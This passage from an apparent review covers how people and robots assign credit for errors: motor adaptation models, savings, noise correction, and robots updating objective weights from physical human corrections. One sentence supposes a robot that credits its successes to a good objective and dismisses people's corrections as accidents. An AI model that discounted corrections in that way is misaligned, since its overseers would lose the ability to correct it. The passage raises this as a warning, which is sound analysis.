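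The simulated arm was also too stiff and too heavily damped for the comparison, so to produce visible errors, Berniker and Kording spun the simulated room five times as fast as the real one and used a mass five times as heavy. Agreement to within a few millimetres is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the disturbances had been the same size.

Later experiments supported the idea that learning transfers in a mixed way. In *Motor learning of novel dynamics is not represented in a single global coordinate system*, Berniker, Franklin and colleagues (2013) changed the posture of people's shoulders, elbows or wrists after training, and no single coordinate system explained how the learning transferred. In *Evidence of multiple coordinate representations during generalization of motor learning*, Parmar, Huang and Patton (2014) trained people's right arms and then tested both arms with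 three versions of the force, one for each candidate coordinate system, and both arms improved in all three. A learner that divides errors between body and world would produce mixtures like these. But as Carroll and colleagues note, people may instead learn about the particular positions they practised in. In that case, no single coordinate system would explain the transfer either, and people wouldn't need to judge what caused their errors.

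The best ratio probably depends on the object too. In the two-source calculation, the cup experiment's shares of 57% for the hand and 24% for the cup correspond to a ratio of about 0.65.

### Putting an estimate away

A Kalman filter cannot store an estimate for later use. When the experimenter switches a force off, the resulting aftereffects gradually drive both estimates back towards zero. By the end the filter retains nothing about the force, so it would learn it just as slowly the second time.

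People relearn something faster than they first learned it, an effect called *savings*. *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning* (2006) describes the usual test for it, in which people learn something new, unlearn it until their behaviour is back to normal (the *washout*), and then learn it again.

*Estimating the Relevance of World Disturbances to Explain Savings* (2011) extends the model to deal with this. In Berniker and Kording's example, the weight of a coffee cup matters only while you are holding it, whereas the weight of your arm always matters. They therefore gave the world estimate a *relevance* variable, which is 1 if a disturbance of that kind is present and 0 if it isn't. The model doesn't observe this variable, so it uses the probability that it is 1. That probability scales both how much the world estimate contributes to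 the next movement and how much the estimate changes after an error.

In the two-source example, a relevance of 1 moves the body estimate by 4 and the world estimate by 1, as before. With a relevance of 0, the body's gain becomes 4/(4+1), so the body estimate moves by 4.8 and the stored world estimate doesn't change.

The current error doesn't reliably indicate relevance, because it disappears once people have learned to compensate. The model instead calculates the error that would remain if it ignored the world estimate and corrected only for the body. If this remaining error is large compared with the noise in vision, a disturbance is probably present. The noise has a standard deviation of 2.5 degrees, so if the odds start even, relevance becomes more likely than not once the remaining error reaches somewhere between about 7 and 10 degrees.

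The 2011 simulations use a rotated cursor instead of a force, with one rotation for the body and one for the world. This table follows a 30-degree rotation through a savings experiment, with invented values for the estimates:

| Stage | Rotation | Body estimate | World estimate | Cursor error | Leftover without the world estimate | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 30° | 0° | 0° | 30° | 30° | Rising |
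| End of practice | 30° | 12° | 18° | 0° | 18° | High |
| Rotation just removed | 0° | 12° | 18° | −30° | −12° | Still high |
| End of washout | 0° | 0° | 15° (stored) | 0° | 0° | Near zero |
| Rotation returns | 30° | 0° | 15° | 30° | 30° | Rising |
| Soon afterwards | 30° | 0° | 15° | 15° | 30° | High |

During the washout, the body estimate falls quickly, which shrinks the leftover and switches relevance off before the world estimate has lost much. When the rotation returns, relevance recovers within two or three trials and brings the stored 15 degrees back with it. The second round of learning therefore starts half finished. (The last row leaves out any new learning.)

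The estimate is not protected from a rotation in the opposite direction. Relevance depends on the kind of disturbance, not its direction, so the opposite rotation also counts as relevant and overwrites the estimate. If people learn one rotation and then its opposite for equally long, the model starts the next day like a beginner, as people did in a published experiment. Berniker and Kording also predict that if the opposite rotation lasted about twice as long as the first, people should return worse than beginners, because they would expect the wrong rotation. They believed nobody had tested this.

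### Sudden and gradual changes

When a rotation grows slowly, each new error is small, and the body estimate, which updates quickly, absorbs most of it. The remaining error stays small for many trials, so the world estimate starts to change late. In Berniker and Kording's simulation, the world estimate ended up a little more than half as large as it did after a sudden rotation.

This one difference produces three effects. Less learning transfers to the other arm, so its errors are about twice as large, as Malfait and Ostry had found. The body estimate is larger, so a larger aftereffect should remain when people let go of the robot, which fits the free-reaching results of Kluzik and colleagues. People should also start the next day with larger errors, and Klassen and colleagues (2005) had observed a slight difference in this direction.

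The first of these has the weakest support, since experiments that used a force channel to measure transfer between arms found no effect of speed. Berniker and Kording also acknowledge a later force-field study in which relearning did not depend on whether the force had first appeared suddenly or gradually. They could not see how the model would explain both that result and Klassen's.

Another oddity is that the model's estimate of the world persists almost perfectly, while its estimate of changes in the body decays quickly. Fercho and Baugh make the more intuitive assumption that causes in the world tend to be brief and causes in the body tend to last. The two accounts agree about gradual changes mainly because relevance keeps the world estimate inactive while errors are small. An experiment that tracked how long each kind of learning lasts would distinguish them.

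If a rotation grows very slowly over many trials, the model's world estimate has more time to catch up and its body estimate has more time to decay. The model therefore predicts that people could show more savings than after a sudden rotation, even if the slow rotation never reached full strength. Nobody would expect this from the simple rule that gradual changes belong to the body. Confirming it would be good evidence for the model, because no one built the model to produce this result.

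### Does the brain do this calculation?

Most of the evidence so far consists of simulations that resemble data the researchers already had. For the 2011 model, Berniker and Kording adjusted three parameters by hand until the curves looked like one published set of results, then kept them fixed for the other experiments. They also chose a starting relevance of 0.75 for the second day, reasoning that people had last held the robot while it was disturbing them. They acknowledge the model's limits, including a finding that contradicts it. People adapt faster when a force weakens than when it disappears, but the model predicts slow adaptation to the weaker force.

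*Towards a neuro-computational account of prism adaptation* (2018) describes a related model that divides errors between vision, the felt position of the limb and motor commands. The model predicted that a force on the hand should shift people's senses too, even though the force creates no conflict between what they see and what they feel. An experiment later confirmed this, which is more convincing than an explanation fitted to existing data. A learner that is unsure of an error's source should apply some of the correction to estimates that were already accurate, and it is hard to see why else a force on the hand would alter perception.

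An experiment by White and Diedrichsen, described by Miall (2010) in *Motor Control*, shows how a system can appear to estimate the causes of errors when it isn't doing so. People moved a cursor that showed the average position of their two hands, so either hand could have caused an error. The less skilled hand corrected more and learned more. Giving one hand a run of bad trials beforehand shifted both correction and learning towards that hand. A Kalman filter would do the same with two arms of unequal uncertainty.

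White and Diedrichsen then made the target jump instead of the cursor. Neither hand was to blame for that, so a system that estimates causes has no reason to favour one of them. The less skilled hand still corrected more. The motor system apparently just responds more strongly with the hand that usually needs it, without working out which hand was at fault each time. (This can't be a single fixed setting, because practice with jumping targets did not change how people responded to a rotated cursor, or the reverse.)

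People also assign credit where a filter would not. *Simultaneous Processing of Information on Multiple Errors in Visuomotor Learning* (2013) describes an earlier experiment in which people moved both hands, knowing which one controlled the cursor. When the cursor rotated, the other hand adapted as well. The source estimation model predicts no learning in that hand, because a hand that cannot move the cursor has a gain of zero. Either the brain's estimates don't use what people know, or some of this learning doesn't depend on estimating sources.

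Savings alone is not enough to show that a learner is tracking relevance, because it has other explanations too. In *A context-free model of savings in motor learning*, Shahbazi, Codol and colleagues (2026) trained 40 simulated neural networks to control an arm, first without a force, then with one, then without it, then with it again. The networks had no relevance variable and no signal to tell them whether the force was on. After the second period without the force, their paths were within 0.1 mm of their original paths, yet they learned the force faster the second time. Some of the learning had survived as a shift in the networks' activity before each movement, in a direction that did not disturb ordinary reaching. Pushing the activity further in that direction increased savings, and pushing it the other way reduced or abolished it. The networks needed thousands of rounds of training,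 so people may well do something different.

The best evidence for something like relevance comes from Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021), in *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires*. In their model, the learner keeps a separate memory for each situation it has met, estimates the probability that it is in each one, and updates each memory in proportion to that probability. They trained 24 people to expect a push one way with one target and the opposite way with another, then gave them single trials in which the target and the push did not always match. The memory for the first situation changed most when both the target and the push were from that situation, and least when neither was. When only one was, the memory changed by an amount in between, as expected if people weight their learning by probability instead of choosing one explanation.

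In another of their experiments, eight people learned a force over 125 trials, and then 15 trials with the opposite force brought their behaviour nearly back to normal. Two more trials with the original force restored much of the original learning, and the recovery lasted until the end of the session. Heald and colleagues had predicted this, whereas a model with only a fast and a slow learning process predicted that the recovery would fade quickly.

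These results suggest that people store estimates and recall them when the situation seems right. They are weaker evidence about how people attribute errors to a source, because a situation in this model is any set of circumstances that calls for its own memory, whether that is a tired arm or a heavy cup.

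## When do people treat an error as no reason to learn?

A learner can also decide that an error has no lasting cause. In the two-source calculation, 1 cm of the 6 cm miss counted as noise, the random variation that practice cannot remove from a movement.

van Beers (2009), in *Motor Learning Is Optimally Tuned to the Properties of Motor Noise*, gives the example of someone who aims a dart at the bull's-eye and hits a point 10 cm to the right. Aiming further left next time makes sense if the aim was off. If the hand just wobbled, it's a mistake. The thrower sees the same miss either way.

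### The cost of correcting noise

Suppose the thrower starts with a perfect aim, and every throw lands at a random distance from wherever they aimed, with variance $\sigma^2$. After each throw, they shift their aim to cancel a fraction $B$ of the miss. Each shift passes some of the last throw's noise on to the next one, and over a long series the variance of the misses settles at

$$\text{Var} = \frac{2}{2-B}\,\sigma^2$$

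Correcting every miss in full ($B = 1$) doubles the variance, which makes the typical miss about 41% larger. The best policy is to keep aiming at the bull's-eye and correct nothing.

But people do seem to correct their own misses. In van Beers's main experiment, eight people made series of 30 reaches to the same target and saw only where their finger ended up. He estimated that they corrected 38% of each error in the next movement. To explain this, he proposes that about a fifth of the noise arises while the brain is planning a movement, and that each plan starts from the previous one, including its random errors. Without correction, planning errors would then accumulate. The table shows the variance of the endpoints, as a multiple of $\sigma^2$, calculated from his formula with and without this carry-over.

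| Share of each miss corrected | No noise carries over | 21% of the noise carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | Grows without limit |
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.94 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.79 |

With the carry-over, the variance is lowest when people correct 40% of each miss, which is very close to what they did.

At that rate of correction, each endpoint is unrelated to the one before, as it would also be if people ignored small misses altogether. To distinguish these possibilities, van Beers secretly showed people only half of each error. Successive movements then became more alike, as expected if people had been correcting their errors and were now correcting them too little.

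### Small rotations among natural errors

Comparing how people respond to their own movement noise and to outside disturbances requires errors of both kinds that are about the same size. In *Cancellation of internally-generated errors from the signal driving motor adaptation* (2018), Ranjan and Smith rotated a cursor by 0, 2 or 4 degrees to either side, in random order over 1,200 trials. They chose these rotations to match the natural scatter of people's reaches, which was about 2.5 degrees. The total error on each trial was the rotation plus the person's own reaching error. When the cursor was rotated 2 degrees to one side, it still landed on the other side of the target more than a fifth of the time, because the hand had strayed more than 2 degrees the other way.

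The researchers knew the rotation and recorded the hand's movement, so they could separate the two on every trial. They compared the reaches just before and after each rotated trial. Using the rotated reach itself as the baseline would have been misleading, because an unusually wide reach is usually followed by a more ordinary one, even without learning.

On the next reach, the 19 participants corrected 23% of the error imposed by the rotation and 0.6% of their own error. For a given rotation, the size of the total error made almost no difference to their response. Among trials with a 2-degree rotation to one side, the total error differed by 6.16 degrees between the fifth of trials with the largest errors and the fifth with the smallest, but people's responses differed by only 0.17 degrees.

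A rotated cursor also makes what people see conflict with where they feel their hand is, and they might have been responding to that conflict. Ranjan and Smith therefore ran a second experiment in which a robot pushed the hand off course, so that the hand and the cursor moved together. The result was nearly the same. People corrected 22.5% of the imposed error and 0.6% of their own.

Kim, Chua and Hu (2025), in *Causal inference, prediction and state estimation in sensorimotor learning*, repeated the rotation experiment with 16 people. Participants corrected about 60% of an imposed rotation (sensitivity 0.599) and about 2% of their own self-generated scatter (0.022, not distinguishable from zero). The difference was as clear as in the earlier experiment, although the response to rotations was more than twice as strong.

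The before-and-after comparison can understate how much people correct their misses. Someone who corrected every miss would tend to reach to the left both before and after a rightward miss, and the two would partly cancel. Kim and colleagues hid the cursor on a random half of the unrotated trials, which reduces the problem because people can't correct an error they haven't seen.

This doesn't fully explain why van Beers found corrections of 38% and Kim and colleagues found almost none. A learner with van Beers's figures should still have shown a clear response in Kim and colleagues' design. One possible reason is that van Beers awarded points for accuracy, so his figure may include deliberate corrections, whereas Kim and colleagues told people to keep aiming straight at the target. Van Beers's participants also reached in many directions, and their first reach to a new target was often more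 than 2 cm off. Those large errors came from poor planning and were worth correcting.

Correcting for the rotations was a mistake, at least within the experiment, because Kim and colleagues followed every rotated trial with an unrotated one. A person who corrected 60% of a 4-degree rotation sent the next reach about 2.4 degrees off course. If people had learned only from errors that were going to recur, they would have ignored the rotations as well. They seem instead to follow a rule that outside disturbances are worth correcting. This is probably a good rule outside the laboratory, where a disturbance such as a heavy watch is still present on the next reach.

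### Weighting the correction by belief

Kim and colleagues explain their results with a model called PIECE (Parsing of Internal and External Causes of Error). It combines three cues about where the hand went: vision, the felt position of the limb and a prediction based on a copy of the motor command. The prediction reflects random errors in the command, so if a slightly wrong command sends the hand 4 degrees to the right, the prediction shifts with it and the cursor appears where predicted.

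The model calculates the probability that something disturbed the cursor, estimates the size of the disturbance and multiplies the two:

$$\hat r = P(\text{perturbed}) \times K z, \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_v^2}$$

Here $z$ is the measured rotation, $\sigma_r$ is the typical size of the rotations the learner expects, and $\sigma_v$ is the learner's uncertainty about what it sees. The next reach shifts by $\hat r$ in the opposite direction. $K$ is the same kind of gain as in a Kalman filter, so the correction is smaller when vision is poor.

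For example, take a learner that knows exactly where its hand went, with $\sigma_v = 2$ degrees and $\sigma_r = 3$ degrees. Before the reach, it considers a rotation as likely as not. The gain is then 0.69, and the model responds to three trials as follows:

| Hand | Rotation | Cursor | Probability of a rotation | Estimated size | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4° right | None | 4° right | 36% | 0° | None |
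| On target | 4° right | 4° right | 69% | 2.8° | 1.9° left |
| 4° left | 4° right | On target | 69% | 2.8° | 1.9° left |

The first two misses look identical on the screen, but only the second produces any learning. In the third case, the cursor hits the target and the model corrects anyway. (The full model also makes vision less certain as the cursor lands further from the target, which the table leaves out.)

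All this requires a very precise sense of where the hand went. In the fitted models, the hand position predicted from the motor command and the felt position had a combined uncertainty of 0.2 to 1.4 degrees, which is generally lower than the uncertainty of felt limb position alone. Kim and colleagues conclude that the prediction must be very accurate. Ranjan and Smith's robot experiment also suggests that the prediction matters. The felt and seen positions of the hand agreed in that experiment, so people could tell that something had pushed the hand only by comparing its movement with the one they intended.

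Automatic recalibration evidently does distinguish between causes, then, even though it ignores what people are told about them. It uses the motor command instead.

### Two models that learn from opposite errors

Wei and Kording (2009), in *Relevance of error*, had proposed a model that also calculates whether an error came from the person or from outside, but uses the answer in nearly the opposite way. In their model, an error within the normal range of a person's movements is probably the person's own, so it is relevant and calls for a correction. A very large error probably has nothing to do with the hand, so the model mostly ignores it. PIECE corrects the errors that it attributes to the outside and leaves the rest alone. (The relevance variable in *Estimating the Relevance of World Disturbances to Explain Savings* is different again, since a large leftover error there makes the world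 estimate more relevant.)

Kim and colleagues fitted PIECE, Wei and Kording's model and two others to their participants' data. In the other three models, learning brings the perceived hand position back to the target, so they all wrongly predicted that people would correct for the scatter in their own movements. PIECE fitted best for all 16 participants.

This is good evidence that people learn from the imposed part of the error. The evidence that they multiply by a belief is weaker, because none of the rival models could separate that part from the rest. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a rule that corrects a fixed share of each rotation would reproduce the same pattern, but they object that such a rule doesn't explain how the brain knows which part of the error is the rotation.

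The two models were also built for different errors. Wei and Kording used errors of roughly 4 to 58 degrees. When someone's reaches normally scatter by 2 or 2.5 degrees, the experimenter has mostly caused almost every error in that range, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people treat their own noise. It does show that corrections stop growing in proportion to the error, which Wei and Kording attribute to people judging large errors irrelevant. PIECE can produce the same levelling-off without that judgment. Its probability of a disturbance is close to 1 for a large error, but the cursor is so far from the target that vision becomes unreliable and the gain falls.

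Much of the remaining conflict arises because "internal" covers two kinds of error. The self-generated error that people ignored in these experiments is the noise term of the two-source calculation. Noise will be different on the next reach, so Wei and Kording's rule is a poor one for it. The rule is sensible for a lasting fault, such as a tired or weakened arm, which a learner should correct because it will cause the same error again.

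Kim and colleagues' experiment can't show how people treat a lasting fault in the body. They count a constant lean to one side as part of the self-generated error, but their analysis measures only responses to changes from trial to trial. So their finding doesn't contradict the cup experiment, where the error came from a constant weight rather than noise.

People leave some lasting errors uncorrected. Even in ordinary reaching, they tolerate a steady bias of 1 or 2 degrees, which may come from a mismatch between where they see their hand and where they feel it.

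### Rotations too small to notice

The corrections in these experiments don't seem to depend on noticing anything. In *Dissociating the behavioral and computational features of implicit motor learning*, Kim, Darley and colleagues (2026) tested 16 people on two days. On one day, they measured how people's reaches changed after the cursor was rotated by 1 to 10 degrees. On the other, people said after every reach whether the cursor had been rotated and were told whether they were right.

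Rotations of 1 degree were enough to change the next reach. At the smallest rotations, people corrected about 50% of the imposed error and 7% of their own error. In the detection task, people needed a rotation of 3.62 degrees to meet the usual standard for reliable detection, which corresponds to being right about 69% of the time.

These two numbers are less comparable than they look, because the detection threshold measures how well someone judges a single reach, while the 1-degree result is an average over many reaches. A small, consistent shift can show up in an average even if no single reach would reveal it. The people who corrected rotations most strongly were no better at detecting them, which is better evidence for two separate processes, though with 16 people only a strong relationship would have been visible.

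The 2026 experiment also tested PIECE against a stronger competing model, the *Comparison Observer*. This model compares the seen position of the cursor with the sensed position of the hand. If the gap exceeds a threshold set for each person, the model corrects a fixed fraction of it. Otherwise it makes no correction. It needs no probabilities and no expectations about how large rotations usually are.

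The Comparison Observer fitted better than PIECE for all 16 people on the reaching task, but PIECE fitted better for all 16 on the detection task. Kim and colleagues infer that the motor system uses a shortcut when it adjusts a reach, and that people weigh the evidence more fully when they have to state a judgment.

They are cautious about the first half of that conclusion. Corrections levelled off for rotations of 6 degrees or more, and the Comparison Observer can reproduce this only by mixing full corrections with trials on which it misses the rotation. People's responses to large rotations didn't fall into two such groups. The model fit better than PIECE partly because most of the rotations were small enough for a fixed fraction to work well, so PIECE may fit better in an experiment with more large rotations.

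In both models, people correct for the outside disturbance rather than for the miss itself. But the follow-up casts doubt on whether the size of the correction depends on a calculated belief.

### Was it a bad choice or a bad movement?

People also have to decide whether a failure should change what they choose, or only how they carry it out. A diner who knocks over their coffee shouldn't conclude that they dislike coffee. In *Credit assignment in movement-dependent reinforcement learning*, McDougle, Boggess and colleagues (2016) studied this with a gambling task in which two targets were always worth the same on average. For example, one might give 10 points 90% of the time while the other gave 90 points 10% of the time.

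People who chose by pressing a key preferred the safe target, while people who chose by reaching, and saw a cursor land just off the target whenever they failed to score, preferred the risky one. Both groups had the same schedule of hits and misses, which the experimenters had fixed in advance. To keep to that schedule, they secretly shifted the cursor whenever a reach would have produced a different result.

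The researchers describe this with a model in which a miss lowers the value of the chosen target by an adjustable fraction:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha_{\text{miss}}\,(0 - V)$$

The parameter $\alpha_{\text{miss}}$ is the fraction of a target's value that a person subtracts after a miss. If someone values a target at 40 points, one miss cuts the value to 20 when $\alpha_{\text{miss}}$ is 0.5, but only to 36 when it is 0.1. The fitted $\alpha_{\text{miss}}$ was high for people who pressed keys and much lower for people who saw their reaches miss. The second group blamed the misses on their own reaching and continued to value the target highly, so its large payouts still attracted them.

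McDougle and colleagues suspected that sensory prediction errors were responsible. If the brain registers that a movement went wrong, that signal could keep the person from learning about the target, without any conscious thought. In their data, telling people whether they controlled the outcome made no difference. Ten people with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that processes such errors, preferred the safe target even when reaching.

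The same laboratories then tested the idea more directly and rejected it. In *Credit assignment in a motor decision making task is influenced by agency* (2018), Parvin, McDougle and colleagues first delayed the cursor by two seconds, which weakens the sensory prediction error. People still favoured the risky target. This preference was weaker than with an immediate cursor, but simply adding two seconds between trials weakened it about as much.

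In a second experiment with 80 people, the researchers told half that a miss meant an inaccurate reach, and the other half that it was a property of the target. On misses, half of each group saw a cursor appear straight ahead, between the two targets, regardless of where they had reached. The cursor made people's reaches drift whichever explanation they had heard, but it didn't affect which target they chose. The explanation did affect that choice, because people who believed that misses were a property of the target preferred the safe target, while people who believed that their own reaches were inaccurate had no consistent preference.

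Parvin and colleagues think the instructions failed in the earlier study because the cursor appeared close to the chosen target, following people's movements well enough that they still believed they were in control.

This suggests that beliefs about the cause matter more for what people value than for how they move. It is reasonable to discount a miss caused by random noise, because it is weak evidence about whether the next attempt will succeed. But the participants who blamed their own reaches were wrong, since the experimenters had decided every hit and miss beforehand. They discounted useful information about how often each target gave a reward because they had been misled about the cause.

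### Taking credit and blaming luck

People also misjudge causes when nobody misleads them. In *Blaming luck, claiming skill* (Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), participants tried to hit a cartoon mole on a touchscreen. Success depended on hitting close enough to the centre during some periods and was random during others, with the rule switching without warning after 28 trials on average. After every attempt, participants said whether they thought the result reflected skill or chance.

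The researchers tested 66 people and analysed 51, leaving out those who performed at chance or never varied their confidence ratings. People chose "skill" more often after a success and "chance" more often after a failure. They were therefore worse at recognising that a failure was their own in the skill periods and that a success was luck in the random periods.

A slight tilt of this kind would be justified. People succeeded on 56% of attempts in the skill periods and 50% in the random ones, so someone who ignored where the finger had landed should put the chance of a skill period at about 53% after a success and 47% after a failure. (This assumes that the two kinds of period took up equal time.)

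Okamoto and colleagues' model fit best when it assumed that people believed the winning zone at the centre of the mole was bigger than it was. Someone with that belief will see a near miss as a good hit that went unrewarded, and so as evidence of chance. Removing this assumption worsened the fit more than removing either of the model's two biases towards positive feedback. The bigger zone is inferred from people's answers, though, and nobody asked them to draw it.

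After a failure, people hit closer to the centre on their next attempt than they did after a success, even when they had just blamed the failure on chance.

The way people explain their successes and errors is therefore a flawed standard for designing other learners. A robot with the same bias would credit its successes to a good objective and dismiss people's corrections as accidents. This would be especially harmful in robots designed to discount some of the corrections they receive.

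## How does a robot decide which feature a push was meant to change?

The simplest learning robot, which Bajcsy and colleagues built in 2017, treated every push as intentional and changed the weight of every feature the push had altered. Most later methods try to make this rule more selective.

### From a push to a whole path

A push lasts a moment, but the robot's features describe a whole path. The robot therefore has to guess which path the person would have liked to see, and it does this by bending its own plan:

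$$\text{pushed path} = \text{planned path} + \mu A^{-1} U$$

Here $U$ lists the person's force at every moment of the path, so it is zero except at the moment of the push. The number $\mu$ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix $A$ ties each point to its neighbours, so the path bends like an elastic band pinned at the start and the goal. Without those ties, only the pushed point would move, leaving a spike in the path. Suppose the path has five evenly spaced points and a push shifts the middle one by 10 cm. With the version of $A$ that Losey and colleagues used in their experiments, the points on either side shift by 5 cm and the ends stay put.

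This step already affects what the robot learns. The person touched the arm at one moment, but the robot compares features along the whole path, including stretches the person had no opinion about. Someone who only wanted the arm to clear the corner of the laptop might have steered it straight back afterwards. The changes of −0.6, +0.1 and +0.3 in the coffee example therefore depend on $\mu$ and $A$ as well as on the person.

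### From two paths to new weights

The robot also needs a model of the person. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that people tend to push towards paths with a low cost, though not perfectly, and that they avoid effort. If $F$ stands for the features of a whole path and $d$ for its distance from the planned path, the probability of a push under the weights $w$ is

$$P(\text{pushed} \mid w) = \frac{e^{-w \cdot F_{\text{pushed}} - \lambda d^2}}{\int e^{-w \cdot F - \lambda d^2}}$$

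The integral runs over every path the person could have pushed towards, which takes too long to compute while someone is holding the arm. Bajcsy and colleagues replace it using *Laplace's method*, which puts a bell curve around the planned path and integrates that instead. This leaves

$$P(\text{pushed} \mid w) \approx e^{-w \cdot (F_{\text{pushed}} - F_{\text{planned}}) - \lambda d^2}$$

The robot starts with the weights $w_{\text{old}}$ and considers large departures from them unlikely. Its prior is a bell curve (a Gaussian) around those weights with variance $a$:

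$$P(w) \propto e^{-\lVert w - w_{\text{old}} \rVert^2 / 2a}$$

Multiplying the two expressions and taking the logarithm gives the quantity that the best weights maximise:

$$-w \cdot (F_{\text{pushed}} - F_{\text{planned}}) - \lambda d^2 - \frac{\lVert w - w_{\text{old}} \rVert^2}{2a}$$

The effort term doesn't contain $w$, so it has no influence on the answer. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule:

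$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - a\,(F_{\text{pushed}} - F_{\text{planned}})$$

The robot shifts each weight in the opposite direction from the change in its feature. If the person's path has less of a feature than the robot's path, the robot penalizes that feature more. The learning rate $a$ is also the variance of the prior, so greater uncertainty about the starting weights leads to larger updates.

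The derivation relies on several approximations:

- The robot keeps a single best guess at the weights instead of a probability for every possible set.
- It treats successive pushes as independent pieces of evidence.
- It plans as though it will know the true objective a moment later, so it never moves in order to find something out.
- Laplace's method assumes that the planned path is about the best one available, which is true only for weights close to the robot's current ones. Further away, the approximate probability of the push keeps growing as the weights get larger, and only the prior keeps the robot from adopting enormous weights.

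Losey and colleagues tested some of these shortcuts in a simulation with one unknown weight. They measured *regret*, which is how much worse the robot's behaviour is than the best possible behaviour, judged by the person's true objective. The fast rule had a normalised regret of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for a slower calculation that kept track of probabilities. The difference is small, but the robot could not have chosen the wrong feature in this simulation because it had only one weight to learn.

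The rule may also explain a complaint from the 2017 study. On a seven-point scale, people rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the robot that returned to its plan, but they didn't find it any more predictable. One participant said that after a hard enough push "it would seem to fall into another mode". Each push changes the weights only a little, but the path can switch abruptly once a different one scores best.

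### Changing one weight at a time

In the coffee example with $a = 1$, the weight on closeness to the laptop rises by 0.6, as it should. But the weights on height and path length also fall, by 0.1 and 0.3 respectively, which is unintended learning because the person had no complaint about either.

*Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018), by the same researchers as the original rule, proposes a remedy that assumes the person means to change just one feature at any moment. Ideally, the robot would work out how the features of its best path would shift if it changed only the laptop weight, then only the height weight, and so on. It would then choose the weight whose predicted shift best matches the push.

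This calculation is too slow for a moving arm. Losey and colleagues therefore simplify it by assuming that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot then finds the feature that changed most and updates only that feature's weight.

The table below compares the two rules for a robot that starts with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The last three columns each give the detour's cost minus the straight path's cost, followed by the path the arm chooses. The second push changes the features by the same amounts as the first, perhaps because the person wants even more room around the laptop.

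| | Weights (laptop, height, length) | Laptop under the straight path | Laptop off to one side | No laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any push | (0.1, 0.2, 0.5) | +0.11, straight | +0.15, straight | +0.17, straight |
| All features, one push | (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | −0.35, detour | −0.07, detour | +0.07, straight |
| All features, two pushes | (1.3, 0, −0.1) | −0.81, detour | −0.29, detour | −0.03, detour |
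| One feature, one push | (0.7, 0.2, 0.5) | −0.25, detour | +0.03, straight | +0.17, straight |
| One feature, two pushes | (1.3, 0.2, 0.5) | −0.61, detour | −0.09, detour | +0.17, straight |

After two pushes, the robot that updates everything has a negative weight on path length. It now prefers long paths, so it takes a detour even when there is no laptop to avoid. The robot that updates only one feature doesn't have this problem. The two also differ after a single push when the laptop is off to one side. In that case, the right answer depends on how much the person minds a longer path, which the push didn't reveal.

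Losey and colleagues compared the rules in a simulation where a person wanted the robot to carry the cup closer to the table. The rules did equally well when the simulated person pushed perfectly. They then simulated a clumsier person who also tended to pull the cup towards their own body. The robot that updated every feature wrongly learned a preference about the cup's distance from the person, who then had to correct it. The person corrected this robot during 5.24 timesteps on average, compared with 3.56 for the robot that updated only one feature.

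### When the largest change is the wrong one

To find the feature that changed most, the robot has to put the features on a common scale, and the choice of scale can change the answer. Suppose a push moved the cup 12 cm further from the laptop, raised it by 3 cm and made the path 21 cm longer. In centimetres, path length changed most. If the designer divides the three changes by typical ranges of 20, 30 and 70 cm, they become 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and distance from the laptop changed most. If the designer had chosen a range of 50 cm for that distance, its change would be 0.24, and the robot would conclude that the same push was about path length.

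Losey and colleagues scale their features to lie between 0 and 1 and note that all of them have the same sensitivity. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means that the scaling partly determines how the robot will interpret a push before anyone touches it. Scaling also matters for the all-features rule, but there it changes only the size of each step, not which weights move.

Even with sensible scales, the largest change can be a side effect. When the laptop is off to one side, the detour changes closeness by only −0.2 but adds 0.3 to the path length. A very protective owner might push anyway. The one-feature robot then lowers the weight on path length from 0.5 to 0.2, leaves the laptop weight unchanged, and still goes straight next time. A second push lowers the length weight to −0.1. The robot now takes the detour, but only because its objective favors longer paths, so it will do the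 same when the table is empty.

This particular mistake couldn't happen in Losey and colleagues' simulations, because they fixed the weight on path length. Fixing one weight loses little, since only the ratios between the weights determine which path is best. But it also kept the rule from being misled by changes in path length, probably the most common side effect of a push, so the simulations were an easier test than they seem. Other side effects, such as tilting the cup, can still mislead the rule.

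The slower calculation would handle side effects better. Keeping coffee away from a laptop usually requires a longer path, so a robot using this calculation would expect path length to increase when someone cares about the laptop. The rule of thumb doesn't account for this.

The rule can also fail when the person wants to correct two things at once, such as lowering the cup and turning it upright in one movement. The robot learns only one of them from that moment. The problem is less serious because the robot updates repeatedly while someone is holding the robot's arm and can pick a different feature each time.

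### Twelve people and a cup

Losey and colleagues tested both rules with 12 people, 11 of whom had technical backgrounds. A robot arm took a cup from the participant and put it on a table. In one task it carried the cup too high, so one weight was wrong. In the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle, so two weights were wrong. The results table compares the one-feature rule with updating everything.

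| Measure | One weight wrong | Two weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between the final weights and the right ones | No significant difference | Better |
| Cup angle under the learned objective | Better | Better |
| Height above the table under the learned objective | Worse | Better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Time and force people spent correcting | No significant difference | No significant difference |

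The rule that assumes people correct one feature at a time therefore helped most when they had two features to correct. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule becomes more useful as the teaching gets more complicated. Participants may also have adapted to the rule. The researchers told them which rule the robot was using and how it interpreted their pushes, but not how to teach it, so they could have chosen to correct the height first and then the angle.

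The worse result for height is harder to explain. Some pushes meant to lower the cup may have changed its tilt more than its height, in which case the one-feature robot would have learned nothing about height from them.

People thought that the one-feature robot was better at learning what they intended (p = 0.031) and that they had less to undo. They didn't rate themselves as more successful at teaching it the task. The rule made no significant overall difference to the regret of the path the arm followed, so the benefit was mostly in what the robot had learned by the end.

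These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They showed that a robot could learn from a push while still moving, when the objective had two or three features that people found easy to understand. Losey and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how well either rule would work with larger or less intuitive sets of features.

### Recording what the robot doesn't know

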